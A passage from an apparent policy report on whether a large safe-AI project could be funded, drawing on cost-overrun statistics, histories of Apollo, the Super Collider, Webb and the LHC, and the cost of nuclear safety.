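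The estimate also depends on where the tail is assumed to start. The 2022 study reports an exponent of 2.3 for cost ratios above 2, but its formula uses a different convention, and the equivalent α is 1.3. With that α, the average is finite and a project in the tail has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding ten times the threshold. About 11 per cent of the projects were in this tail, so out of 1,000 IT projects, roughly 106 would cost more than twice their budget and five would cost more than twenty times their budget. With thresholds between about 7 and 19 times the budget, α fell below 1.

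IT may not be the only field with an infinite average cost overrun. Budzier and Flyvbjerg mention an earlier study of theirs that found the same for the Olympic Games, though the power-law exponent is very hard to estimate from so few Games.

A funder needs to know whether it could survive a bad case, whatever the exact value of α. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest that a company ask what would happen if its biggest technology project went 400 per cent over budget and delivered only 25 to 50 per cent of the expected benefits. A government could probably absorb such a loss on a €1 billion laboratory, but a charity that had raised the same sum from donors probably could not.

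### What causes the overruns

Flyvbjerg attributes budgets that are too low mainly to optimism. The passages that Friedemann reproduces describe research in which people named a time by which they were 99 per cent sure they would finish a task, and only 45 per cent finished by then. Planners of big projects often list the tasks, estimate each one and add up the results. This leaves out illnesses, late deliveries and anything else not on the list.

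Some planners also understate costs on purpose. After retiring as mayor of San Francisco, Willie Brown wrote that in public works "the first budget is really just a down payment", because nobody would approve the real cost. Economists who studied the Tokyo Olympics concluded that the International Olympic Committee had pressed the organisers to announce budgets below expert forecasts.

Both explanations fit nuclear power, where nearly every project overruns. They fit IT less well, because if budgets were generally set too low, the typical project should go over budget, and the typical IT project is on budget. Something else must explain why a few IT projects go so far over budget.

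One-off design may explain why some types of project overrun more than others. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders repeat the same job and improve at it, whereas much of a nuclear plant is specific to its site. Power Magazine reports that after 1976 experience reduced overruns in solar and wind power, but not in nuclear plants. The 2026 comparison of 23 project types suggests that custom-built designs and hasty decisions cause the extreme overruns in IT. It also reviews four older explanations, which the data neither proved nor refuted: the field is young, software is invisible, goals are unclear, and the people affected resist the change. If one-off design does cause overruns, a safe AI project with a new design would be riskier than the data centre that houses it.

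The 2022 study proposes that problems spread between connected components, and tests the idea with a simulation. The simulated IT project has 300 components, each expected to cost one unit. Of these, 148 have no connections that can pass on a problem, 150 are each connected to between one and five others, one is connected to 25, and one to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, the researchers picked a component at random and multiplied its cost by a random number between 1.1 and 280. They then applied the same multiplier to every component connected to it, every component connected to those, and so on.

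Suppose the multiplier is 100. If the problem stays in one component, the whole project costs 399 units instead of 300, an overrun of 33 per cent. If the same problem starts in the component with 75 connections and spreads only to the 75 components connected to it, the project costs 7,824 units, about 26 times its budget.

The simulated overruns followed a power law with an α of about 1.5, but only above 29 times the budget, whereas in the real data the power law began at twice the budget. The highest ratio the simulation could produce was 280, so the fit covers less than a tenfold range. The researchers also assumed that a problem passes from one component to the next at full strength, because they had no evidence on how much it weakens. The simulation shows that chain reactions can produce extreme overruns, but not that they caused the real ones.

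If chain reactions are the cause, dividing a project into separate modules should help. Emirates Bank did this when it replaced its core systems. A merger with another bank doubled the project's size partway through, yet the project finished only 18 per cent over its initial estimate and 7 per cent late. Flyvbjerg and Budzier chose this case because it went well, so it proves little by itself.

Building in short rounds may help too. Hofman, drawing on 30 years as a consultant, argues in *IT Projects Break all the Rules* that it is the only approach that works for large software projects. An earlier comparison of 42 software projects, cited in the 2022 study, modestly supports building this way. Projects with flexible methods needed 9 per cent more work than planned on average, compared with 29 per cent for projects that completed one phase before starting the next. This counts somewhat against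 the Singularity Institute's plan to finish the theory before building anything, though 42 projects are too few to show much about rare disasters.

### How many projects keep all their promises

The most quoted statistics count the projects that met their budget, their schedule and their promised benefits. The published versions differ:

| Sample | On or under budget | Also on time | Also delivered the benefits |
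|---|---|---|---|
| 3,022 projects | 27% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| More than 16,000 projects | not given | 8.5% | 0.5% |

The first row comes from Saïd Business School and the second from *How Big Things Get Done*. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, from strategy+business, puts the second row the other way round, reporting that 91.5 per cent of projects go over budget, over schedule or both, and that less than 1 per cent keep all three promises.

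The mix of projects probably accounts for much of the difference. Across all 25 types in the 2024 comparison, weighted by sample size, about 48 per cent of projects were on or under budget. IT makes up nearly half of that sample, and without it the figure falls to 39 per cent. For a sample with fewer software, road and mining projects and more dams and railways, the figure could easily be 27 per cent. No single percentage describes big projects in general, so a funder should look at the types most like its own project.

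In both rows, few of the projects that keep to budget also finish on time. In the smaller sample, about one in ten do. The public-sector IT projects show the same pattern, typically keeping to budget but finishing late. Delay would hurt a safe AI project most if the project were racing against less careful rivals.

Figures for schedules and benefits are also less certain than those for cost, because fewer organisations record them. The 2022 study had data on cost overruns for 4,677 projects but on schedule overruns for only 962. The researchers also sought data on benefits but analysed only cost, schedule and effort.

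These counts are also a harsh test. A project that finishes a month late and 2 per cent over budget fails it, as does one that costs ten times its budget. The feasibility objection depends on whether funders would still get a working system at a price they could afford, and many projects that fail the test would meet that standard.

### Disputes over samples and definitions

Besides objecting to the choice of budget, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that Flyvbjerg's original sample of 258 transport projects did not represent transport projects in general, and that he would have needed 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that they had always acknowledged that the sample was unrepresentative, and that the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the population. An opinion poll in Iceland, for example, needs as many respondents as one in the United States. They are right about sample size,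 but a sample of any size can be unrepresentative if it consists of whatever data were available.

The critics also call it a "canard" that nine in ten transport projects overrun. The figure in Flyvbjerg's data was 86 per cent. His team points out that Love himself found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects, or 95 per cent, even though he measured from the later budget set at contracting, which should make overruns rarer.

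The other research that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cite in their support is not very comparable with Flyvbjerg's. In five studies of American highways, the average project cost between about $1 million and $5 million, compared with $349 million in Flyvbjerg's sample, and two of the five deliberately selected projects with overruns. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found that most projects finish close to their announced cost, but it had no early cost figures for 68 per cent of its projects and assumed that these had not overrun in their early stages. Of the 51 projects for which its researchers collected the data themselves, 65 per cent overran, and the average overrun was 52 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in Flyvbjerg's data.

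Flyvbjerg's side has the better evidence on whether overruns are common, but outsiders cannot fully check it because many organisations supply their figures only under non-disclosure agreements. Low participation is another problem. Of the 367 firms the researchers approached for the 2022 study, 29 agreed to take part. Like other gaps in the data, this one probably means that the true overruns are larger than those recorded.

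The causes of cost overruns are less certain. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence for optimism as the main cause rests on flawed methods, and that supporters of this explanation apply it to almost everything. We can tell from budgets and final costs that the budgets were too low, but not what the planners believed when they set them.

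*Appendix A How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, in a book from Cambridge University Press, observes that a project with a large overrun is almost never the project planners originally costed. Some managers therefore refuse to count the extra spending as an overrun, because the customer got something better. The appendix counts it anyway, since the final cost exceeds the approved budget. A safe AI project would face this problem whenever its tests revealed a danger nobody had planned for. Fixing the danger would serve the project's purpose but still require money the funders had not promised.

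The best-known failure rates for software come from the Standish Group, an American consultancy. Its first Chaos Report, in the mid-1990s, classified only 16 per cent of projects as successful and reported an average cost overrun of 189 per cent. *Double Whammy* (2013) reviews ten studies with much lower average overruns, of 33 to 34 per cent. Researchers Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold questioned Standish's overrun figure in 2006, partly because the company had not explained how it chose its projects.

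Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef later criticised the definition of success, which depends on whether a project stays within its original estimates. An organisation can improve its success rate on this definition by asking for bigger budgets. The same criticism applies to the 59 per cent of IT projects that keep to budget in Oxford's data, since some may have done so because their budgets were generous.

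### Cancelled projects

Almost none of these figures show how often funders abandon projects. The 2022 study left out terminated projects because organisations tend not to record those projects' final performance. *How big energy projects get done*, a post on an investors' forum, notes that Flyvbjerg's wider database also includes only completed projects.

In July 2023, the Australian state of Victoria cancelled the 2026 Commonwealth Games after the expected cost reportedly rose from 2.6 billion to between 6 and 7 billion Australian dollars. A database of completed games would omit this case. Olympic hosts, by contrast, sign a contract that makes them pay for any overrun, and the opening date is fixed. They therefore have little choice but to finish, which may be one reason every Olympics in the data overran.

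Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including terminated projects would make IT's record look worse. It would certainly lower the share of projects that succeed. The effect on cost overruns is less clear, because funders who stop a project early may have spent less than its original budget. Cancellation can also end the worst projects before their overruns become extreme, so the largest overruns in one field might be smaller than in another only because its funders give up sooner.

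Separate surveys cover cancellation, but they are old and rely on what people choose to report. The Standish Group's first Chaos Report put the cancellation rate for software projects at 31 per cent. Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru surveyed IT departments around the world and found that about 16 per cent of projects in 2005 and 12 per cent in 2007 ended before delivering anything. Their survey is the better guide because they published their methods and Standish did not. If 15 per cent of IT projects are cancelled and 59 per cent of the rest keep to budget, about half of all projects started will finish on budget.

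A completion rate of 84 to 88 per cent is well above both the sceptic's 50 per cent and the more hopeful 70 per cent in the earlier calculation. But ordinary IT projects are mostly short, and a long project gives its funders many more chances to cancel it. If the risk of cancellation were 5 per cent a year, a one-year project would have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding cancellation, and a ten-year project only about 60 per cent.

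## Large programmes that were finished, cancelled or kept going for decades

A ten-year programme needs funding in about ten budgets. Audits and official histories show how some very large programmes secured it, and in which year others failed to.

| Programme | First estimate | Final or latest cost | Planned | Actual | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $148 million (1942) | $2.2 billion | 1942–44 | 1942–46 | Finished |
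| Apollo | $20 billion (1961) | $25.8 billion | 1961–69 | Landing in 1969, last flight in 1972 | Finished |
| Human Genome Project | $3 billion (1990) | $2.7 billion | 1990–2005 | 1990–2003 | Finished |
| Large Hadron Collider | 2.8 billion Swiss francs (1996) | 4.3 billion Swiss francs | 1996–2005 | 1996–2008 | Finished |
| James Webb Space Telescope | $0.5 billion (1997) | $9.7 billion | 1997–2007 | 1997–2021 | Finished |
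| Superconducting Super Collider | $5.3 billion (1987) | Over $11 billion projected, $2 billion spent | 1987–96 | 1987–93 | Abandoned |
| Advanced Automation System (US air traffic control) | $2.5 billion (1983) | $7.6 billion projected, $2.6 billion spent | To the mid-1990s | To 1994 | Abandoned, parts reused |
| National Programme for IT (England) | £6.2 billion (2004) | £9.8 billion | 2002–10 | 2002–11 | Abandoned, parts still in use |
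| Yucca Mountain repository | $57.5 billion (2001) | $96.2 billion projected, about $15 billion spent | 1987–98 | 1987–2010 | Abandoned |
| ITER | €5 billion (2006) | About €25 billion | 2006–16 | 2006–2034 (expected) | Under construction |

The first estimates were made at different stages in the projects, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The estimate for Yucca Mountain, a planned store for nuclear waste in Nevada, dates from fourteen years after Congress chose the site. The estimate for the National Programme for IT, which was meant to give patients in England electronic health records, covers only the main contracts. The total for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is uncertain because the partner governments contribute much of the machine as finished parts instead of cash. In 2018 the US Department of Energy suggested a total of $65 billion, which ITER disputed. The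 2024 plan from ITER's managers added €5 billion to an earlier figure of about €20 billion.

Half of these ten programmes were finished, but they are famous cases and not a random sample, so another list could give almost any proportion. *The Iron Law of Megaproject Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2017) describes a failed search for enough projects of a billion dollars or more that had kept all their promises for a statistical study. Of these ten, probably only the Human Genome Project would qualify.

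The costs of the Webb telescope and the Manhattan Project grew most, to 19 and 15 times their first estimates, but both programmes were finished. Congress cancelled the Super Collider when its projected cost had roughly doubled. The size of an overrun alone therefore doesn't determine whether a programme survives.

### Apollo

The Soviet Union sent the first person into space in April 1961, and later that year Congress agreed to pay for a Moon landing. NASA's cost estimators expected the whole programme to cost close to $7 billion. The Strategist, an Australian defence website, quotes an account in which managers padded this to between $10 billion and $12 billion. James Webb, the head of NASA, raised the estimate to $20 billion within hours and sent it to the vice-president, which left his senior colleagues "aghast", one of them recalled.

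That change is the main reason Apollo appears to have kept close to its budget. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, gives a total of $19.4 billion, 3 per cent below Webb's figure. The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* also counts ground facilities, salaries and overheads, and gives a total of $25.8 billion, 29 per cent above Webb's figure. These totals would be overruns of about 180 and 270 per cent against the estimators' $7 billion.

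Webb also expected the sense of crisis to fade, so he tried to commit the president and Congress to the programme for the long term. He had little success, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, and NASA had to win Apollo's funding again every year. Spending peaked in 1966, when the programme took 2.2 per cent of the federal budget. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. Congress investigated and kept funding the programme. By then the deadline was less than three years away and the most expensive year was over, which must have made it easier to continue.

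Support had started to weaken well before the first Moon landing in July 1969, and it fell quickly afterwards. President Nixon decided that space should compete for money like any other domestic programme. The historian John Logsdon, quoted in the Planetary Society's *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (2014), thinks this decision can be called a major mistake, but also "a valid reading of public preferences".

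NASA cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970, less than six months after the first landing. George Low, a senior NASA official, denied reports that four flights would be cancelled, saying that would "waste the investment we have made". Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the text of an official NASA history, records both his denial and the decision about ten days later to stop making the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the astronauts. In September NASA cancelled two more flights. Budget cuts that month took $50 million from Apollo, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. That is about 0.2 per cent of the programme's cost. Some of the hardware for the cancelled flights ended up in museums, according to Scientific American's *Down to Earth*.

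The first of Apollo's five official goals was to land Americans on the Moon and bring them back, and what happened to the budget suggests that politicians had been paying mainly for that. The cancelled flights would have served two of the other goals, exploring the Moon scientifically and learning to work there.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider was designed to send protons round an 87-kilometre tunnel in Texas and collide them at an energy of 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), over 20 times that of the leading American machine. The Reagan administration backed it to win back American leadership in particle physics. In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to start construction.

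Later that year it became clear that the design needed roughly $2 billion more to be reasonably sure of producing enough collisions. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky proposed lowering the energy to 35 TeV, which would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. An advisory panel decided in 1990 to keep it at 40 TeV. Riordan (2016), a historian of the project, argues that this choice was partly political. CERN was already planning the 14 TeV machine that became the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and had a tunnel for it. The closer the American collider's energy was to 14 TeV, the more likely Congress was to ask why the United States didn't join the Europeans.

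In January 1991 the Department of Energy raised its estimate of the collider's cost to $8.25 billion. This left out $1.2 billion of related costs, including much of the cost of the detectors that would record the collisions. The department was also counting on $1.7 billion from foreign governments, which had contributed about $15 million by the end of 1992.

The House voted to end the project in June 1992, by 232 to 181, but the Senate rescued it. President Clinton's first budget then proposed to build it more slowly. A slower project needs less money in any one year but more in total, because it has to pay staff and overheads for longer while prices rise. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, told Congress that the proposal would add three years and at least $1.6 billion. He spoke for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which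 audits federal spending. The collider's laboratory had calculated that with $650 million of federal money a year, the collider would be finished 18 months late and cost $570 million more, and that with $550 million a year it would never be finished, because overheads and inflation would absorb most of the money after 2000.

Clinton's budget projected between $551 million and $591 million a year for the collider from 1995 to 1997, followed by a jump to $812 million. Under this plan, the collider could be completed only if a later Congress agreed to pay far more per year than the current one. The government had invested about $1.6 billion by then, but the remaining cost of over $9 billion was higher than the official estimate for the whole machine two years earlier.

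In June 1993 the House voted against the collider again, by 280 to 150. *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat* reports that *Science* magazine polled the members who had changed sides, and that most said they still approved of the project but felt obliged to attack the deficit. The Senate voted to continue, but in October the House voted against it again, by 282 to 143, and the Senate gave way. Workers had dug 11 of the 54 miles of tunnel. Congress redirected the $640 million meant for the next year's construction to closing the project down.

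The deficit can't fully explain the vote against the collider, because the House kept the space station that same week in June, by a single vote. *Looking Back* (1993), an early assessment by the American Institute of Physics, points out that the station had many of the same problems but supported far more jobs, in more places. It also mentions the shortage of foreign money, the missing accounts and the large group of new members elected to cut spending. Of those 113 members, 81 voted against the collider.

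Riordan concludes that the machine was too big for one country. In early 1993 the energy secretary circulated a draft letter from Clinton asking Japan's prime minister for a billion dollars. The National Security Council objected that it might give the impression that the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia, and the letter was never sent. Riordan thinks that a collider of half the energy, or an extension of the existing laboratory near Chicago, would probably have survived. He estimates that starting on an empty site in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost. His case is plausible, but nobody can check what Congress would have done with a cheaper machine.

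### The James Webb Space Telescope

The Webb telescope, named after the man who raised Apollo's estimate, had the opposite start. Its first estimates were very low and NASA raised them repeatedly:

| Year of estimate | Cost | Expected launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $0.5 billion | 2007 |
| 2001 | $1 billion | 2007 or 2008 |
| 2002 | $2.5 billion | 2010 |
| 2005 | $4.5 billion | 2013 |
| 2009 | $5 billion | 2014 |
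| 2011 | $8.8 billion | 2018 |
| 2021 | $9.7 billion | 2021 |

NASA did not formally commit to building the telescope until 2009, and GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) puts the cost overrun from that date at 95 per cent. When astronomers ranked the telescope as their top priority in 2001, they relied on an estimate that was about a tenth of the eventual cost.

Some of the growth came from limits on annual budgets. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) attributes about half of the 2005 increase to delays, including a year from a late decision to use a European rocket and ten months from limits on what NASA could spend in 2006 and 2007. More than a third came from changes to requirements and other changes. An independent panel reported in 2010 that the engineering was going well but the budgeting was not. When managers ran short of money in one year, they put off work to the next,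 which raised the total cost and used up later reserves. The panel wanted another $250 million in 2011 and 2012, but Congress did not provide it.

In July 2011 the House subcommittee responsible for NASA removed all funding for the James Webb Space Telescope. It described the project, fairly, as billions of dollars over budget and badly managed. The Senate subcommittee restored the money two months later. Its chair, Barbara Mikulski, represented Maryland, where NASA managed the project. She had also asked for the critical review of the project. *Concerted Effort Underway to Save Webb Telescope* (Lucibella, 2011) describes the campaign to save the telescope, which included statements from professional societies and a letter from 32 Nobel laureates. Supporters also cited jobs. Mikulski said that cancellation would eliminate 2,000 of them, and lobbying slides from Arizona State University showed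 that companies in 27 states were making the hardware.

*Astronomers fret over Webb Telescope's future* (Roylance, 2011) reports that astronomers were split over Webb's funding, since the extra billions it needed might come out of other missions. NASA reduced the opposition by spreading the cost across the agency instead of taking it all from science. It also commissioned a study of alternatives, which concluded that no other combination of telescopes could do the same science sooner or for less money. *The Next Great Observatory* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2011) summarises that study and the panel's findings.

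Congress approved the new plan in November 2011, with a limit of $8 billion on the cost before launch. The committee's chairman, Ralph Hall, called it NASA's "last opportunity to hold this program together", according to AIP's *House Science Committee Hearing Highlights Concerns About Webb Space Telescope* (2012). But in 2018, after technical faults and poor workmanship had caused further delays, NASA told Congress it needed more time and money, and Congress paid again. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021 and has worked very well.

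### What kept funders paying

**Money already spent.** Flyvbjerg argues that large projects are very hard to drop because their backers commit themselves early. In *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), GAO judged that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, but Congress ended the project eighteen months later. Apollo is an even clearer exception, since NASA cancelled its later flights to save a tiny fraction of what it had already spent.

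A sensible funder ignores past spending and asks what it will cost to finish. By that standard Webb was in a much better position than the Super Collider:

| | Super Collider, October 1993 | Webb, summer 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | $2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Still needed to finish | About $9 billion | About $4.5 billion |
| Progress | One-fifth complete | About three-quarters of components delivered or in production |
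| Foreign help | Very little money | Rocket and instruments from Europe and Canada |

Spending therefore protects a project from cancellation if it brings completion closer. This is a problem for research whose remaining cost nobody can estimate. If a safe AI project had spent a billion euros and nobody could estimate whether it needed one billion more or ten, it would look to its funders more like the collider.

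The Manhattan Project and Apollo both began from fear of a rival, the first from fear of a German bomb and the second from fear of Soviet leadership in space. Dreier (2026) writes in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win". Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and Dreier expects Artemis, NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, to spend about $105 billion by the same point.

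But Webb had no rival of its kind, and the LHC went ahead after its main competitor had been cancelled. The Manhattan Project also continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, although the war with Japan was still on. The Super Collider had a rival, and the rivalry hurt it. Because its purpose was to beat Europe, its managers could hardly offer Europeans an equal partnership, and they felt unable to build a smaller machine. A safe AI project has plenty of rivals, but a funder afraid of losing a race may prefer to pay for whichever project is fastest.

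The Manhattan Project is the extreme case of a programme with a powerful patron. President Roosevelt approved it in secret, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what Stine calls essentially a "blank check". Its costs could rise fifteenfold because hardly anyone outside the project was able to object. Few civilian programmes could expect that treatment, and it would be undesirable for a dangerous technology.

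A patron is less decisive in ordinary politics. Mikulski chaired the Senate subcommittee that controlled Webb's funding, and J. Bennett Johnston, an equally determined supporter of the Super Collider, chaired the one that controlled the collider's. Johnston saved the collider in 1992 but couldn't in 1993. A patron can also leave, or lose to a persistent opponent. A law named Yucca Mountain as the site, and nuclear electricity customers had paid into a fund for it for decades, but Nevada never accepted it. Work stopped when a president took Nevada's side.

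Stine compares the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme with American research on energy technology, which expanded after the 1973 oil crisis. The bomb and the Moon landing were each a single goal, and anyone could tell when it had been achieved. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including a wider range of energy sources, commercial success and environmental protection. The government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas new energy technology had to sell in a market. The research budget fell when oil prices fell in the 1980s. Congress had set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support projects too risky for industry, and it closed in 1986.

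Energy research continued, however. In 2008 dollars, it received $118 billion from 1974 to 2008, more than Apollo's $98 billion or the Manhattan Project's $22 billion. But it received only about $3 billion a year, compared with $7 billion for Apollo. Governments will evidently support a vague goal for decades if the yearly cost is modest, but they seem reluctant to spend heavily on one.

A safe AI project resembles energy research in some of these respects, because "safe enough" is a matter of degree and the threat is disputed and may be gradual. A project could improve its chances by choosing an intermediate product that people can see working. A clear goal would not guarantee success, however, since the Super Collider had one and was still cancelled.

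**Protection from annual votes.** The LHC also ran into trouble. Its estimated cost rose by more than half between 1996 and 2009, there was a serious overrun in 2001, and dozens of magnets failed in September 2008. Riordan attributes its survival largely to CERN's governing council, which consists of representatives of the member governments and usually decides by consensus. The managers could therefore settle the 2001 overrun there without facing a public vote on whether to continue. The council had also refused to approve the full machine until countries outside CERN, including Japan, India, Russia and the United States, had promised to contribute. The Super Collider's managers started building before looking for partners.

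ITER has survived a fivefold increase in cost and a delay of at least 18 years, partly because its partners signed an international agreement and none of them can easily end the project alone. Such a treaty helps continuity, but it can also keep a project going when a fresh decision might have stopped it. Apollo, Webb and the Human Genome Project all finished despite annual budget votes, but those votes made Webb and the Super Collider more expensive, because each budget shortfall pushed work into later years.

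Ten cases are too few to measure how much each of at least five possible causes matters. Funding may not be the problem at all. Governments paid billions for both software programmes, the air traffic system and the English health records system. These failed mainly because the suppliers could not deliver software that did what users needed, and because the requirements were too ambitious or kept changing, which a treaty would not have fixed.

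### Paying for operation

Some funders have paid to build a machine but not to keep it in use. NASA stopped producing the Saturn V and was left with no way to put very large loads into orbit. It still had the drawings, but building and flying such a rocket also requires factories, suppliers and experienced workers, which are lost within a few years once production stops.

The cost of running a machine relative to building it varies widely. In 2011 NASA expected to pay $8 billion to build Webb and $780 million for its first five years of operation, which is about $156 million a year, or 2 per cent of the construction cost. CERN's budget is somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year, so three or four years of it equal the 4.3 billion that the LHC cost to build. This comparison overstates the LHC's relative running cost, because CERN's budget pays for the whole laboratory, including other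 experiments and work on future machines. The 4.3 billion also leaves out much of the labour and the parts that other countries supplied. With those included, the construction cost was close to $10 billion.

CERN has operated since 1954. Its founding convention requires each member state to contribute roughly in proportion to its national income, so its scientists do not have to argue for the laboratory's existence every year. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain returned in 1983. The laboratory could absorb these losses because no member pays for most of it. CERN has also avoided Apollo's problem of having nothing left to do, because members always have a next project to support. It builds each new machine as an extension of the old ones, reusing tunnels and equipment and keeping the same experienced staff.

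The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico shows how a successful instrument can decline without anyone deciding to abandon it. It cost about $9 million to build and opened in 1963. By the mid-2000s it needed more than $10 million a year, roughly a sixth of its construction cost after inflation. In 2006 a review for the National Science Foundation, its main funder, recommended large cuts to free money for newer telescopes, and proposed closing Arecibo if no other partners came forward. Other organisations took over part of the cost, and Arecibo continued on a tighter budget. Two of the cables holding up its 900-tonne platform failed in 2020, and on 1 December the platform fell through the dish. Nobody has shown that more money would have prevented the collapse, since engineers had underestimated how much the cables had weakened. The foundation decided not to rebuild the telescope.

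The Manhattan Project had an easier transition. It formally ended in 1946, but Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission to take over its work, and the armed forces wanted more nuclear weapons every year. Continuing demand is a more dependable source of money than admiration for a past achievement. A safe AI system might have such demand if companies or governments relied on it for daily work. It would also need more upkeep than a telescope, which can do useful science for decades with the same mirror. An AI system that competes with frontier AI would need a successor and new safety tests within a year or two. Its funders would be paying for something like CERN's succession of machines, at a much faster pace.

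## What safety-critical engineering has cost, and how AI is changing the price

Nuclear power is the usual example of how much rigorous safety work can cost. Safety rules for American plants became much stricter, costs rose steeply, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 nobody began building a new reactor in the United States for thirty years. Very reliable software has a more encouraging record, and AI has recently started to lower the cost of producing it.

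### How much of the nuclear cost increase came from safety

Engineers generally expect a technology to become cheaper with experience. One set of guidelines for new reactors assumes that once 8 gigawatts of a design exist, its cost falls by 6 per cent each time that capacity doubles. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) compared such assumptions with the record of 107 American plants and found that costs rose by about 115 per cent with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Over three doublings, a plant would become 17 per cent cheaper under the guidelines, but almost ten times as expensive at the historical rate.

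That average could include individual designs that became cheaper, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed. All four became more expensive as utilities built more of them, and for three, the first plant was the cheapest.

A study of one common Westinghouse nuclear plant design divided its cost increase between 1976 and 1987 among 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 per cent of the increase, and the materials, equipment and labour that went into the plant itself caused the rest. Safety rules raise indirect costs too, so safety may have caused more than 28 per cent of the increase. The people who compiled the government database behind these figures blamed the increase partly on new regulations, on redesigns and rework made in response, and on managers preoccupied with inspections.

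The cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30 per cent of that increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction, and another 30 per cent to design and procedural changes that companies developed off site. They attribute the remaining 40 per cent or so to productivity losses that no regulation directly required.

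Some of the design changes also served safety. Westinghouse's newest reactor, the AP1000, relies on natural air flow for cooling in an emergency, so it depends less on its operators. For the air to flow, engineers had to separate the steel shell from the concrete around it. Each layer then had to support itself, and the steel became five times thicker. Safety therefore probably accounted for between 30 and 60 per cent of the increase in the containment building's cost. Applying this range to a whole plant is risky, because the building's direct cost was only 3 or 4 per cent of the total.

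Much of the remaining increase looks like poor management. Interviews with construction workers showed that they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for materials or tools or were in the way of other crews. At the two most recent American projects, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost estimators assumed. The researchers calculate that automated construction could cut the cost of today's containment building by 34 per cent, and stronger materials could cut it by 37 per cent, but in both cases the building would still cost more than it did in 1976.

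Changing a half-built plant is particularly expensive, which is a reason to think about safety from the beginning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how engineers do this with safety cases, which Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965. Engineers start a safety case with the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. The paper criticises AI researchers for using safety cases mainly to argue that a finished model is safe to release. Its concern is the quality of the argument, but the nuclear record suggests there is also a financial reason to start early. A developer who discovers a serious hazard only after training may have to pay for much of the training again.

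### Countries where costs rose less

Many other countries built similar reactors with much slower cost increases than the United States, and in South Korea costs fell continuously. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in a single night. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

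The researchers link South Korea's success to how it organised construction. The country first imported large foreign reactors and later developed its own design, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the researchers worked. A single utility designs, builds, owns and operates all the plants. Earlier research on France also found savings when the same firm built several plants of the same model.

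*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) rejects both the study's method and its conclusion. South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs seem to have fallen since the 1970s, and its figures come from the utility, without an independent audit. For France, the study used a total of €73 billion, which leaves out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs and €23 billion of interest. Koomey and his colleagues also think the early demonstration reactors, whose costs did fall, were too small and too different from modern plants to show anything about them.

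Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) answer in *Apples and oranges* that interest rates and financing vary so much between countries and periods that including them would hide changes in the cost of construction itself. Lovering also rejects the charge that they chose favourable countries, pointing out that the study shows rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan (*A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, American Nuclear Society).

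Overnight costs better show whether builders are improving, but the critics' measure is more relevant to the feasibility objection because a funder must also pay interest, which grows with delay. If a plant costs €10 billion before interest, its owner borrows at 5 per cent and spending is the same every year, interest adds about €1 billion when construction takes five years and €2.6 billion when it takes ten. South Korea's unaudited figures are weak evidence that costs can fall under strict safety standards. There is much stronger evidence that costs rose at very different rates in different countries, which means that nuclear safety alone does not explain the American increase.

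The accident at Three Mile Island doesn't fully explain the American increase either. Koomey and colleagues agree that it led to stricter rules and longer construction, but 40 per cent of US nuclear project cancellations happened before it.

### Two projects with the same reactor

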